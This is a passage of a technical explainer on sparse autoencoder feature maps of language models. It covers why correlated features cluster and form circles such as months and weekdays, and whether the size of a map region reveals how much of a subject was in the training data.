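The first term is the word's own signal. The sum is the interference, where each other word j in the chunk adds the dot product of its vector with wᵢ. The last term is a constant that can be negative.

If words occurred independently, the interference would be noise, and the network would do best to keep the dot products small and use a negative constant to push what remains below zero, where ReLU removes it. But "December" makes "Christmas" more likely, so a positive dot product between the two helps rebuild "Christmas", mostly in chunks where the word appears. In the trained network, "Christmas" on its own is reconstructed as only 0.2 instead of 1, and words such as "December" and "Day" supply part of the rest. A chunk that mentions all twelve months doesn't produce a false "Christmas", because the months' contributions almost cancel out.

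Sharing directions also requires smaller weights. To rebuild each word from its own signal, the network must have vectors of length about 1, so the squared weights add up to about 10,000. Without the ReLU, the best solution would project the data onto their m main directions of variation, as PCA does, and the squared weights would add up to only m. Weight decay, a common training technique that penalizes large weights, therefore favours arrangements in which correlated words share directions.

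In a smaller experiment, Prieto and colleagues found that the arrangement of features depends on how many hidden dimensions the network has. They generated 12 artificial features correlated in a cycle, like the months. With fewer than 6 hidden dimensions, the network put the features on a circle. With 6 to 10, it arranged them in opposite pairs, as the older toy models predicted. With 12, it put each feature at right angles to all the others.

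The researchers laid out the vectors for the real words with UMAP, using 15 neighbours and cosine similarity. At m = 200 they saw distinct clusters for categories such as verbs, proper names and sports. The science cluster had separate areas for medicine, astronomy, chemistry and biology. The clusters weakened by m = 800 and reappeared when the researchers added weight decay. This comparison relies on looking at UMAP plots, which can exaggerate clusters, but all the plots used the same settings.

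The measurements for single words are stronger evidence. "Beatles" and the surnames of the band's members are too rare to get nearly independent directions. The network recovers almost none of the variance of one of these words when it is the only input, but more than half in real chunks. For "Beatles", context improved the reconstruction in 81% of the validation samples containing the word. When the same context appears without the word, the negative constant and the ReLU suppress the false signal.

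On this account, neighbours on a map are things that writers mention together, even if they are different kinds of thing, so "December" belongs with "Christmas" as much as with "January". This agrees with the link that Li and colleagues found between co-firing and decoder vectors in their lobes. How tightly a family clusters would also depend on how much room it has in the model. As m grew, the vectors for the months moved to right angles while those for Roman numerals still lay in order. A family may therefore show no visible cluster because the model represents it especially well.

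Conversely, a concept can have a sensible position on a map even if the model represents it poorly. Words for which the network recovered less than 30% of the variance still clustered by meaning. The network had placed them in the right area based on the words around them, but hadn't learned to tell them apart reliably.

Prieto and colleagues describe their setting as deliberately simple and far less rich than a language model. They also have no full mathematical account of when helpful interference prevails over filtering. They found clusters and a circle of months in a two-layer transformer, but they trained it to list words that had already appeared rather than to predict the next word.

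The design also can't show whether vectors lie close together because their words are correlated or because the words have similar effects. The network uses the same vector to store a word and to read it back, so "December" raises the values of words that occur with it. The experiments also differ from a feature map, which shows the decoder vectors of a sparse autoencoder rather than the model's own directions. Feature absorption can draw decoder vectors together even if the model keeps the underlying concepts apart.

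### Circles from co-occurrence

Correlations can also determine the arrangement within a family, such as the months. January shares more chunks with December and February than with August. When Prieto and colleagues applied PCA to the twelve month vectors of a network with m = 1,000, the months lay on a circle in calendar order. PCA on the raw data gave the same circle.

Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, prove that such circles should appear in simple word-embedding models, which learn a vector for each word from how often pairs of words occur near each other. These models approximately encode the main eigenvectors of the table

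Mᵢⱼ ≈ log [Pᵢⱼ / (Pᵢ Pⱼ)]

where Pᵢⱼ is the probability that words i and j occur together and Pᵢ and Pⱼ are their separate probabilities. An entry is zero if two words occur together as often as chance would predict. For months, the entries depend almost entirely on the interval between them, so January and February have about the same value as November and December. The eigenvectors of a table with this symmetry are waves around the year. The longest waves give month t the coordinates

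(cos(2πt/12), sin(2πt/12))

which trace a circle. Shorter waves add ripples to it. The predicted shapes match those that the researchers measured in word embeddings and in large language models.

In a further test, Karkada and colleagues deleted every sentence that mentioned two months. The months still formed a circle as long as the embedding had a moderate number of dimensions. They attribute this to the many other words that depend on the time of year. "January" and "February" both occur near words for winter, so the model can learn their relation from the surrounding vocabulary. Two features can therefore lie close together because of correlations in the text, even if they never fire together.

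The same reasoning extends to other symmetries. *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (2026) applies it to the chords in Bach's chorales and to objects in the night sky. For the sky objects, positions computed from word co-occurrence match the true positions on the celestial sphere only roughly, with a median cosine of 0.68.

### Concepts that need several dimensions

A position on a circle takes two coordinates, so no single direction can represent it. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* defines when a concept needs several dimensions. A two-dimensional concept is reducible if it splits into parts that vary independently, such as latitude and longitude, or into parts that never occur together, such as breeds of dog. A circle can't be split in either way, because each coordinate limits the values the other can take.

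The definition helps to explain why one concept can fill a whole region of a map. A sparse autoencoder could cover a plane with a few decoder vectors, but most points would require a combination of two. Training penalizes feature activation, so the dictionary tends to learn more vectors, each close to one part of the circle. A single feature then provides most of the reconstruction at any point, and neighbouring features have similar directions.

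The MIT researchers clustered decoder vectors, rebuilt activations from one cluster at a time, and used PCA to look for such shapes. They found circles for the days of the week and the months in both GPT-2 Small and Mistral 7B, and for the years of the twentieth century in GPT-2 Small. The circles were clearest in the second and third principal components because the first measured how strongly the concept was present, so the full shape is more like a cone.

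Such clear shapes may be rare. The three GPT-2 clusters ranked 9th, 28th and 15th among 1,000 on the researchers' measure of irreducibility, and many of the other high-ranking clusters had no obvious interpretation. The researchers don't know whether they missed some shapes or few exist.

*SAE feature geometry is outside the superposition hypothesis*, a post from the AI safety organization Apollo Research, identifies the order of the days as the surprising part. Superposition alone does not explain why Monday lies between Sunday and Tuesday. Co-occurrence may explain it, at least for concepts that follow a calendar.

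### How a map hides a circle

A circle in activation space can become a blob or a broken arc on a map. Suppose that seven decoder vectors, one for each day, have a shared part of length s and a part of length r that points to the day's position on a circle. For two days at an angle θ on the circle, the cosine between their vectors is

(s² + r² cos θ) / (s² + r²)

The angle between adjacent days is 360/7, or about 51 degrees.

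| Days apart | No shared part (s = 0) | Equal parts (s = r) | Large shared part (s = 2r) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.62 | 0.81 | 0.92 |
| 2 | −0.22 | 0.39 | 0.76 |
| 3 | −0.90 | 0.05 | 0.62 |

When the features for the seven days of the week have a large part in common, each is among the nearest neighbours of all the others. UMAP with 15 neighbours would link all seven and probably draw them as a small clump in which their order is hard to see. A viewer would correctly conclude that the features are related, but would not see that they form a cycle.

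If the features for the days of the week lie on a circle and have no shared component, Monday and Thursday point in nearly opposite directions. Monday has a higher cosine with most unrelated features than with Wednesday or Thursday, so each day is linked to the two adjacent days and to 13 unrelated features. These links may separate the days on the map. Average linkage could also split the days between branches. Single linkage would do better because it can join each day to the next around the circle.

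If more features divided the circle, each feature's neighbours would cover only a short stretch of it, and UMAP could recover the circle more easily. But the layout can still break the circle into an open curve, as Kobak and Linderman's experiment showed. Rebuilding activations from the group of features and applying PCA to them, as the MIT researchers did, is a better way to check for a suspected circle than looking for a ring on the map.

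### Groups that fire together

If several features cover one concept, their firing patterns may identify the group better than their directions. Clarke, Bhatnagar and Bloom counted how often features fired on the same token in GPT-2 Small and Gemma 2 2B, scored each pair with the Jaccard coefficient, and kept only the strongest links. In one GPT-2 group of eight features, seven each fired on one day of the week. The eighth looked like another Tuesday feature when examined alone, but it fired with the others on day names without a leading space, so a label based on it alone would omit its role in the group.

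PCA on the firing strengths of the eight features again showed the days in order on a ring. The network of co-firing links did not reproduce that order. A map based on co-firing might therefore keep the days together but lose their cyclic order.

Another group of features, from a Gemma Scope dictionary with about 16,000 features, fires on the word "of" in phrases about quantities. One feature responds to "some of" and another to "all of". Both fire on phrases in between, but the first is stronger for "many of" and the second is stronger for "almost all of". A map would show them as two dots with similar labels, but not that their relative strengths indicate where a phrase falls between "some of" and "all of".

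Grouping features by co-firing can also leave out an obvious member. One Gemma group covers the number words from "two" to "ten" but not "one". The feature for "one" is closer to the general direction for number words than the group's features are, but it seldom fires with them. Clarke and colleagues suspect that absorption is the cause. They also found that the groups became smaller and less common in wider dictionaries.

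Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, found cases in which comparing decoder vectors does not reveal a group of related features. They studied concepts such as temperature, colour and age in Llama 3.1 8B, where the activations for each concept lie on a curved, low-dimensional shape called a manifold. A sparse autoencoder could represent such a shape with a small set of features that all fire together, or divide it among features that each cover a small part. The trained autoencoders did something in between, with many overlapping features. Among the features for calendar years, some covered a decade, while others fired on every year with the same last digit. A map could easily place these two kinds of feature in different regions, although both describe the same timeline.

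The researchers also tried to recover groups with a statistical model borrowed from physics, the Ising model. It assigns each pattern of active and inactive features the probability

p(s) ∝ exp(Σ Jᵢⱼ sᵢ sⱼ + Σ hᵢ sᵢ)

where sᵢ is 1 if feature i fires and −1 if it doesn't, and the first sum runs over pairs. The number hᵢ accounts for how often a feature fires in general. The coupling Jᵢⱼ measures how strongly two features encourage or exclude each other once the rest are taken into account. Both signs matter, because features that cover different days should exclude each other, whereas features that jointly describe one day should fire together.

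In a comparison of features for colours, days and temperature, the couplings and a simpler measure of co-firing separated the three groups well, but decoder cosine did not. The comparison used only three features per concept, too few to establish how often decoder cosine fails. Its result agrees with the first column of the table above, where two days of the week can have a strongly negative cosine. A weakness of simple co-firing is that it also links separate concepts that occur in the same texts.

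A group of features can also cover a shape that the model doesn't use. *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* looks for triangles and similar shapes in Gemma 2 9B whose corners stand for possibilities, such as first-, second- and third-person text, and whose interior stands for uncertainty between them. The main test checks whether position in the shape predicts the next token's probability better than the best single feature. Only 5 of 13 candidate groups passed on at least one of two sets of samples. The control used only three random groups, and the paper describes one of them inconsistently, so the result is preliminary.

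### Presence and value

A circle may come from correlations in the text or from a quantity that the model needs for a calculation. Prieto and colleagues therefore distinguish presence-coding features, which record whether something such as the word "cat" is there, from value-coding features, which record a number such as a latitude or the sine of an angle. A linear classifier or probe can read both kinds of information from the activation.

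Presence-coding features should form a circle only if their correlations follow a circular pattern and the model has too few dimensions to keep the features orthogonal. Value-coding features form a circle whenever the values themselves lie on one, even if nothing in the data is correlated.

To demonstrate the second case, the researchers trained a small network to give the compass direction between pairs of the 1,000 largest US cities. No pair appeared twice, so co-occurrence couldn't reveal which cities were close. The network still learned coordinates, and a linear probe trained on some of the cities placed the others on the US map with an R² of 0.98. The network's accuracy fell from 98% to 93% when the researchers kept only the directions that encoded the coordinates, and to 22% when they removed those directions.

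Twelve month dots stand for twelve concepts if the features are presence-coding, but if they are value-coding, the dots may be convenient pieces of one quantity, which another training run could divide at different points. Bhalla and colleagues suggest this is one reason repeated runs learn different features. It also makes it harder to infer the amount of training data from the number of dots in a region.

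Language models may use both kinds of coding for months. Llama 3 8B answers 143 of 144 questions such as "Four months from January is" correctly. In early layers, the MIT researchers moved the activation's position on the circle of months to another month and replaced the rest of the activation with its average over all the questions. This shifted the model's answers almost as much as copying in the whole activation from a question about that month. GPT-2 also has a circle of months but answers only 10 of the 144 questions correctly. Together with the circles in word embeddings, this suggests that co-occurrence can create the circle and that more capable models then use it for arithmetic.

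### Telling the explanations apart

Features for days of the week and months are the most studied examples, but they are poor test cases. They predict similar tokens, occur in similar texts and belong to a cycle, so under every explanation they should be close. Pairs of features that share only one of these properties would be more informative.

Features may have similar decoder vectors because they have similar effects on the model's output or because they occur in the same documents. To find out which matters more, a researcher can compare pairs of features that share only one of these properties. Features for full stops in court judgments and in recipes should have similar effects but rarely appear in the same document. "December" and "Christmas" share many documents, but "December" is likely to be followed by a date and "Christmas" by "tree" or "Eve". Similar effects matter more if pairs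 like the full stops consistently have the higher decoder cosine similarity, and co-occurrence matters more if pairs like "December" and "Christmas" do. The researcher should measure co-occurrence from the words in the text rather than from feature activations, because features with similar decoder vectors tend to fire together whatever the reason for their similarity.

Comparing models of different sizes would test the role of compression. If correlated features lie close together because the model has too few dimensions, related features should be farther apart in models with more dimensions and closer together in models trained with stronger weight decay. The Pythia models would suit the size comparison because they differ in size but share their training data. The dictionaries would need similar widths and sparsity, since feature splitting and absorption also change the angles between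 decoder vectors.

For a continuous concept, the points between features should have a meaning. In Mistral 7B, the activation for "very early on Monday" is closer to Sunday than the activation for "very late on Monday" is. When Bhalla and colleagues gradually moved Llama's activation from Wednesday to Thursday, the probabilities of the model's answers changed smoothly. The same test could be applied to a region of cookery features by moving an activation from "onion" to "garlic". If the model's predictions pass through no sensible intermediate food, the region is more likely a group of separate concepts than one continuous concept.

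## What the size of a region says about the training data

Training text influences a feature map. In the word experiments by Prieto and colleagues, for example, words that often occur together ended up in the same cluster. A further claim is that a region is large because the training data contained a lot of text on its subject. Hussein and colleagues make this claim when they write that many of the 16,384 features on the PAIR map concern programming and code, "likely reflecting the training data distribution".

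The argument needs three premises:

1. The map has many features about code, and not just a large area of them.
2. The more text on a subject the autoencoder sees in training, the more features it learns for that subject.
3. The autoencoder's training text has roughly the same mix of subjects as the language model's.

Most people would accept the conclusion without a map, because developers routinely train language models on code. But if the argument is sound, it should also work for subjects such as law or medicine, where nobody knows in advance how much text the training data contains.

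### From area to a count

A region's area on a UMAP plot is a rough guide to how many features it contains. The colours, which mark clusters, are less reliable because they depend on where the mapmaker cuts the cluster tree. If the cut leaves code as one cluster but splits ordinary prose into twenty, code will look like the model's main subject even if prose has more features.

Hussein and colleagues avoid this problem by talking about the number of features, but they don't give a figure. Searching the map for "code" wouldn't give an accurate count, because it would miss a feature labelled "closing brackets in JavaScript". A person could instead classify a random sample of the labels. If 120 out of 400 were about code, the estimated share in the whole dictionary would be 30%, give or take about 4.5 percentage points.

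Deciding what counts as code would probably cause larger errors than the sampling. A count based on category names would carry over mistakes like those on Marcílio-Jr and Eler's map, where several code features ended up under "Markers". Labels also depend on the texts used for labelling. A feature for opening brackets may fire in code, mathematics and ordinary prose. If most of its strongest examples come from code, the labelling model will label it a code feature, but a corpus with less code could have led to a different label.

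### Which concepts get a feature

The best evidence that features follow the amount of text comes from the part of *Scaling Monosemanticity* on which concepts have a feature of their own. Templeton and colleagues took 100 to 200 concepts from each of four categories (chemical elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables). They picked concepts whose one-word names have few other common meanings, and included both concepts that are common in text and concepts that are rare.

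*Scaling Monosemanticity* looked for a concept's feature by giving Claude 3 Sonnet a short prompt that named the concept and noting the five features that fired most strongly on the last token. Claude labelled these features, and a person judged whether any label singled out the concept. The standard was fairly strict. A feature labelled as being about mid-twentieth-century physicists "such as" Richard Feynman would not count as a Feynman feature, while one whose label said "especially" Richard Feynman would just pass.

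The researchers then compared the results with how often each name appeared in a stand-in for the autoencoder's training text. Common concepts nearly always had a feature, and rare ones nearly always lacked one. In all four categories, concepts had an even chance of getting a feature at a similar frequency, slightly below one divided by the number of live features.

| Dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet | Live features | Even chance of a feature at slightly less than |
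|---|---|---|
| About 1 million features | About 1 million | 1 mention per million tokens |
| About 4 million features | About 2.7 million | 1 mention per 2.7 million tokens |
| About 34 million features | About 12 million | 1 mention per 12 million tokens |

Rescaling the frequencies by the number of live features put the results for the three dictionaries on nearly the same S-shaped curve. This suggests that a dictionary would need about a billion live features to have a feature for a concept mentioned once in a billion tokens.

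The relationship is regular and holds across a twelvefold range of dictionary sizes, which is useful for anyone who wants to learn about the training data from a map. The measurements have some noise. The researchers counted a name only when it had a space on each side, so they would have missed "Paris" before a comma, and they note that the search for the element "lead" also counted the verb. They considered only the five strongest features, so they would have missed a dedicated feature that ranked sixth.

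But the study measured whether a concept has at least one feature, while the argument about the PAIR map depends on how many features a whole subject has. Templeton and colleagues also point out that a dictionary can represent a concept without a dedicated feature. For example, a feature for large cities that aren't capitals and another for places in New York State would together identify New York City. A subject with few dots on the map may therefore be well covered by features in other regions.

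If the same rule held for a Gemma Scope dictionary with 16,384 live features, a concept would need to make up about 0.006% of the text to have an even chance of getting a feature. *Gemma Scope* reports that dictionaries of this width were trained on 4 billion tokens, so a concept at this threshold would have appeared about 244,000 times. Rare concepts would lack features because the dictionary has no room for them, not because the autoencoder had too few examples.

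### Volume and variety

The threshold applies to single concepts, so the number of features for a subject depends on how its text is divided among concepts. Suppose, for simplicity, that a concept gets one feature if its frequency is above 1/(dictionary width), and none otherwise. In an invented example, four subjects each make up 1% of the text. Software licences repeat the same 40 phrases equally often. Cookery has 150 equally common ingredients and techniques. A gazetteer, or geographical index, lists 5,000 places equally often. The news covers 10,000 concepts, a few very common and most rare.

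| Subject | Features at 1% of the text, width 16,384 | Features at 2% of the text, width 16,384 | Features at 1% of the text, width 1,048,576 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licences, 40 phrases | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Cookery, 150 concepts | 150 | 150 | 150 |
| Gazetteer, 5,000 places | 0 | 0 | 5,000 |
| News, 10,000 concepts of unequal frequency | 16 | 33 | 1,071 |

The training data has the same number of tokens for each of the four subjects, but the number of features per subject on the small map ranges from 0 to 150. Doubling the amount of text changes nothing for three of them. The gazetteer is invisible on the small map but is the largest region on the map with about a million features, although the text is the same.

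Only the news behaves roughly as the argument requires. The example assumes that its concepts follow Zipf's law, a common pattern in language in which the k-th most frequent item is about 1/k as frequent as the first. If the subject has a share F of the text and V concepts, the frequency of its k-th concept is

F / (kH), where H = 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/V

In a dictionary of width N, this concept gets a feature if its frequency is above 1/N. The number of features is therefore about

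FN / H

as long as that is less than V. The count rises in proportion to F, the subject's share of the text. Templeton and colleagues also mention Zipf's law, as a speculative explanation of their curve.

Real subjects probably resemble the news more than the gazetteer, so more text should usually mean more features. However, comparing two regions also requires their concepts to follow similar curves, and the curves for code and prose may well differ. A programming language has a small set of keywords that programmers use constantly, which should limit the number of concepts, but there are many languages, each with its own syntax.

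### Splitting and the weight of errors

Another complication is that a concept can have more than one feature. Bricken and colleagues found hundreds of features for "the" in their one-layer model, such as one for "the" in physics and another for "the" in mathematics, and similar families for "a", "of" and full stops. They think the model represents these separately because the combination of the word "the" and a physics context predicts the next word better than the two facts added together. They say the sparsity penalty may also cause some of the splitting.

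A subject's distinctive writing style can increase its feature count. A dictionary may have features for the full stop, the comma and "the" in legal writing, and a labelling model may describe all of them as legal. The law region then grows with the number of common words and punctuation marks that are used differently in legal text, even if the language model represents no more legal concepts.

Splitting can keep the proportions of a map stable. Across the three dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet, the number of San Francisco features rose from one to two to eleven, close to the increase in live features, so the city's share of the dictionary hardly changed. But in the same neighbourhood, a group of earthquake features appears in the two larger dictionaries and has no counterpart in the smallest. These are selected examples, and nobody seems to have measured how the shares of whole subjects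 change with width.

The training loss also gives some tokens more influence than others. For the Gemma Scope dictionaries, the loss on one token is

‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (number of features that fire)

Suppose feature i fires on a fraction pᵢ of tokens and reduces the squared error by gᵢ on average each time. If the other features stay the same, adding it lowers the average loss by

pᵢ (gᵢ − λ)

A dictionary with limited room should favour the features with the highest values, so a rare feature can be included ahead of a more common one. For example, a code feature that fires on 0.01% of tokens and reduces the error by 8λ each time it fires has a value of 0.0007λ, while a prose feature that fires on 0.02% of tokens and reduces the error by 3λ has a value of 0.0004λ.

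The squared error depends on the length of the activations. If the activations for one kind of text are twice as long as for another, the same relative error produces four times the squared error, so training favors using more features for that text. Gemma Scope divides all the activations at a site by a single number before training, which makes different layers comparable but keeps the differences between tokens within a layer. Comparing the lengths of activations for code and prose in Gemma 2 would be easy and would show whether this effect matters for the PAIR map.

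The formula also explains why frequent tokens get so many features. Suppose a feature fires on 5% of tokens, and replacing it with ten narrower ones reduces the error by 0.1λ on each of those tokens. The total gain is 0.005λ, or about 0.00056λ for each of the nine extra features. This is more than the gain from the prose feature above, so splitting the common feature would be a better use of the extra features than learning the new concept.

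The number of code features is compatible with a wide range of shares of code in the training data, and rules out little except a share close to zero. If 3,000 of the 16,384 features on the PAIR map were specific to code and each fired on at least 0.006% of tokens, together they would fire at least 18 times per 100 tokens. If only one of them fired on any given token, code would have to make up at least 18% of the text. But in the layer 12 dictionary that Li and colleagues studied, about 41 features fire on a typical token, and if all of those were code features whenever the text was code, a share of about 0.45% would be enough.

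### Two bodies of text

Even a perfect estimate of the autoencoder's training text might not describe the language model's. For Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind used text from the same distribution as the pretraining data of Gemma 1, the previous generation, and ran it through the Gemma 2 models. The two generations probably learned from similar text, so the third premise is plausible for the PAIR map. But the *Gemma Scope* paper doesn't specify how similar, and it gives no breakdown of the text by subject, so even an exact count of the code features couldn't be compared with the share of code in the text.

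The researchers ran the models on different parts of the Pile and measured how much worse their predictions became when the autoencoders' reconstructions replaced the true activations. The autoencoders did worst on Europarl, a multilingual collection, and best on a collection of mathematics problems. The researchers conjecture that Europarl was hard because the training text was mostly English, and suggest that the mathematics problems were easy because they are very formulaic. A small drop in prediction quality can therefore mean either that the autoencoder saw a lot of similar text or that the text is easy. The feature count is ambiguous in the same way, since it also mixes the volume of text with its variety.

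Templeton and colleagues trained their autoencoders on text very similar to Claude 3 Sonnet's pretraining data. When a concept lacked a feature, they could not tell whether this was because the concept was rare in the autoencoders' training text or in the model's.

Separating the two requires changing one body of text and keeping the other fixed. *SAEs are highly dataset dependent*, an interim report by Kissane and colleagues, does this for the small chat model Qwen 1.5 0.5B Chat. They trained two dictionaries of 32,768 features on activations from the same layer, with the same settings and 400 million tokens each. One used text from the Pile, and the other used LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of real conversations with chatbots.

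Each dictionary explained about 81% of the variance in activations on its own kind of text. On the other kind, the chat dictionary explained 74% and the Pile dictionary 75%. This drop is modest, so much of what each dictionary learned must be useful for both kinds of text.

The difference was much larger for refusal, which is common in chats and rare on the web. The researchers took the average difference between the model's activations on harmful and harmless requests as the direction for refusal. They then tried to rebuild this direction from the features of each dictionary. One feature from the chat dictionary matched it better than 32 from the Pile dictionary. The chat feature fired just before a refusal, while one of the three most important Pile features fired on line breaks, often in text about chemistry.

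A map of the dictionary trained on the Pile might have no visible region for refusals, and a viewer could wrongly conclude that the model had seen few of them. The dictionary's training text affected how well it reconstructed the refusal direction more than the version of the model did. A dictionary trained on chats for the base version of Qwen, which has had no chat training, reconstructed the direction better than one trained on the Pile for the chat version.

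The chat version in this last comparison is the base version with some further training, so the two share nearly all of their training text. The comparison therefore doesn't show that a model's own training data is unimportant. Kissane and colleagues also tested only one small model and trained one dictionary on each dataset, so some of the differences could come from the random starting weights. They did not count the features for each subject.

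Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) reports a similar experiment on a much larger model. The largest dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet had few features specific to biological weapons. The closest ones concerned dangerous or illegal items in general, such as bombs and drugs. When the researchers added synthetic text on the subject to the autoencoder's training data, they found more specific features, for example for text about modifying pathogens. The language model was the same throughout, so the new features came from the change in the autoencoder's training data. Anthropic presents this as an informal result and gives no counts.

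A small region is weak evidence about what the language model was trained on, unless the autoencoder was trained on a fair sample of the same text. A large region is somewhat better evidence, because the autoencoder can only learn patterns that are present in the activations, and a model never trained on code would probably have fewer code-related patterns. It would still have some, since Heap and colleagues found features for single tokens even in randomized models that had learned nothing.

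Some training data may barely change a map. Gemma Scope found that dictionaries trained on the base version of Gemma 2 9B worked almost as well on the instruction-tuned version, at least when measured by the model's predictions. The paper speculates that instruction tuning mostly changes how much the model uses its existing features, and adds a few chat-specific ones that have little effect on predictions. If so, a map that shows every feature as an equal dot would look nearly the same before and after instruction tuning.

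### A map made from chat data

For the map of Llama 3.3 70B mentioned at the start, Goodfire trained the autoencoder only on the chat dataset LMSYS-Chat-1M, while Llama was trained mostly on other text. McGrath and colleagues were surprised by how many subjects the map covered anyway. It had clusters for biomedical knowledge, physics, programming, cognitive biases, and the sounds and letters of words. People ask chatbots about all of these, so it is easy to explain why the map has regions for them. But the size of a region would reflect what people asked about at least as much as what was in Llama's training data.

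McGrath and colleagues offer two possible explanations for why features for formatting tokens and stock phrases, such as the model's knowledge cutoff date, form islands on the map. The first is that special tokens, such as the one that marks the beginning of a text, often have very long activation vectors. The vectors for their features might then be very long too, which would put them far from all the others.

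This explanation depends on how the mapmakers measured distance, which the article doesn't specify. If they used cosine similarity, which ignores length, a long vector would be isolated only if it also pointed in an unusual direction. Gemma Scope excluded the tokens that mark the beginning and end of a text because very long activations cause trouble in training. For its instruction-tuned dictionaries, it also left out the standard words before each user's message, partly for the same reason. A map of Gemma Scope should therefore have fewer islands of this kind, even if Gemma handles special tokens as Llama does.

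The second explanation is memorization. Every chat contains the knowledge date, so the autoencoder and the model may both have memorized it, and a memorized phrase may be represented differently from other text. Bricken and colleagues saw something similar in their one-layer model, where a chain of features in one of the larger dictionaries responded to successive parts of a standard warranty disclaimer that appears at the top of many open-source software files. Both explanations could be true, for different islands. A simple first test would be to compare the lengths of the isolated features' vectors with those of the other features.

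Either way, the number of features in the islands doesn't follow the amount of text. The knowledge date appears in every chat but takes only a few features to represent because it hardly varies, which makes it a more extreme version of the licence example in the table. The date line probably comes from the template that wraps each conversation. If so, its island isn't evidence of what users wrote or what Llama was trained on.

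The map also has gaps because Goodfire removed about 3.5% of the features, including dead features and features for harmful content, mostly graphic descriptions of crime. It removed about 30% from an earlier dictionary for Llama 3.1 8B. McGrath and colleagues note that the harmful features reflected parts of the chat data, so anyone using the published map as a guide to that data would miss those parts. Goodfire had withdrawn the demo and the programming interface by February 2026, which makes these questions harder for outsiders to check.

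### Features that did reveal the data

Researchers have learned facts about a training set from single features. The "pone" feature for PLOS ONE citations fires on 0.02% of the tokens in the Pile. Bricken and colleagues conclude from this that at least one token in 10,000 is an abbreviation for a PLOS journal, and that the Pile is strongly biased towards scientific writing. A planned search would probably have missed this, because few people would have thought to look for "pone" in a large collection of general text.

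The evidence here is how often the "pone" feature fires, which a map doesn't show. On the map, "pone" is one dot among thousands and looks the same as a feature that fires a hundred times less often. The inference also had good support, because the researchers had checked that the feature nearly always meant what they thought when it fired strongly, and they ran it on the Pile, the training text for both the model and the autoencoder.

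The frequency fits the rule that Templeton and colleagues later found for Claude 3 Sonnet. By that rule, with about 3,900 live features in the dictionary, a concept would need a frequency of slightly less than 0.025% to have an even chance of getting a feature. One example can't confirm the rule, but the rule may explain why such a specific abbreviation had a feature in such a small dictionary.

In the same model, Bricken and colleagues found several features for transcripts of IRC, an old internet chat system. One feature would make certain tokens more likely, and those tokens would then activate another, so the model could produce a user's name followed by a remark about Linux. The researchers presume that the Pile contains many such transcripts. The remark about the PAIR map uses the same reasoning on a larger scale, but here anyone can check the data, because the Pile is public.

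### Measuring text with features

When the text is available, the simplest improvement is to count how often a region's features fire rather than how many features it contains. Gemma Scope measured how often each feature fires over 20,000 sequences of 1,024 tokens, or about 20 million tokens. In wider dictionaries, most features fired less often, but a small group kept firing on a very large share of tokens.

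Suppose one region has 4,000 features that each fire on 0.05% of tokens, and another has 400 features that each fire on 1%. On average, two features from the first region and four from the second fire on each token, so the second region accounts for twice as much activity with a tenth as many features.

Firings still don't translate directly into amounts of text, since features for code can fire on prose, and one token can activate several features from the same region. A researcher can correct for this with reference texts whose subject is known. If feature i fires at rate rᵢₖ in reference text k, then its rate in a mixture of these texts is

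rᵢ = Σₖ wₖ rᵢₖ

where wₖ is the share of text k in the mixture. For example, a feature might fire on 2% of tokens in code and 0.1% in prose. If it fires on 0.48% of tokens in an unknown collection of the two, code makes up 20% of the collection. With thousands of features there are far more equations than unknowns, so the shares that fit best should be fairly precise. A poor fit would suggest that the collection contains something the reference texts don't.

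Features can also show how two collections of documents differ when nobody knows what to look for. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) measures the share of documents in which each feature fires, subtracts one collection's share from the other's, and lists the features with the largest differences. To compare a target collection with several others, it subtracts the highest share among the others from the target's share, so a feature ranks highly only if it is more common in the target than in every other collection.

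The researchers tested this on film descriptions sorted by genre and on one model's answers to the same questions in different tones, so they knew the differences in advance. They also used the method to compare different models' outputs on the same prompts. They report that it found bigger differences, at a lower cost, than two methods based on language models. This use of features avoids the weakest step in the argument from region size. Both collections are analyzed with the same dictionary, so if it has too many code features, they are present on both sides of the subtraction.

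The comparison still misses any subject that no feature in the dictionary responds to. The paper suggests that one drop in its results may have occurred because Goodfire had removed harmful features from its dictionary.

Subtraction also favours common features. A feature found in 50% of one collection and 40% of the other differs by ten percentage points, while one found in 1% of the first and none of the second differs by only one. The second feature may be far more interesting, because it could be a journal abbreviation or a licence that identifies a source. A ratio would rank it higher. *LatentDiff* (2026), which compares collections of images, combines a sparse autoencoder with density-ratio estimation. It estimates how much more likely an image is under one collection than under the other, and uses this to pick out the most distinctive images. However, ratios are unreliable for rare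 features, since a feature that fires in two documents in one collection and none in the other could do so by chance.

All these methods require the text itself, which outsiders don't have for Gemma 2. To learn about hidden training data from a map, researchers would first have to calibrate the map. They could train autoencoders of the same width on one model, using text that was 5%, 10%, 20% and 40% code, and plot the number of code features against the share of code. They would then have to repeat the experiment with language models trained on different amounts of code, keeping the autoencoders' text the same. The second experiment would take much more compute, but small models might be enough to show whether the language model's training text or the autoencoder's has the larger effect.

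Sampling text from Gemma 2 may be an easier way to estimate how much code it was trained on. A base language model is trained to imitate its training text, so if a researcher generates thousands of documents from it without a prompt, the share of code in them should be roughly the share in the training data. The estimate would have errors, because the model imitates some kinds of text better than others and the sampling settings affect the output. But it would not depend on a second body of text, the width of a dictionary or the labels, and anyone can try it with the published models.
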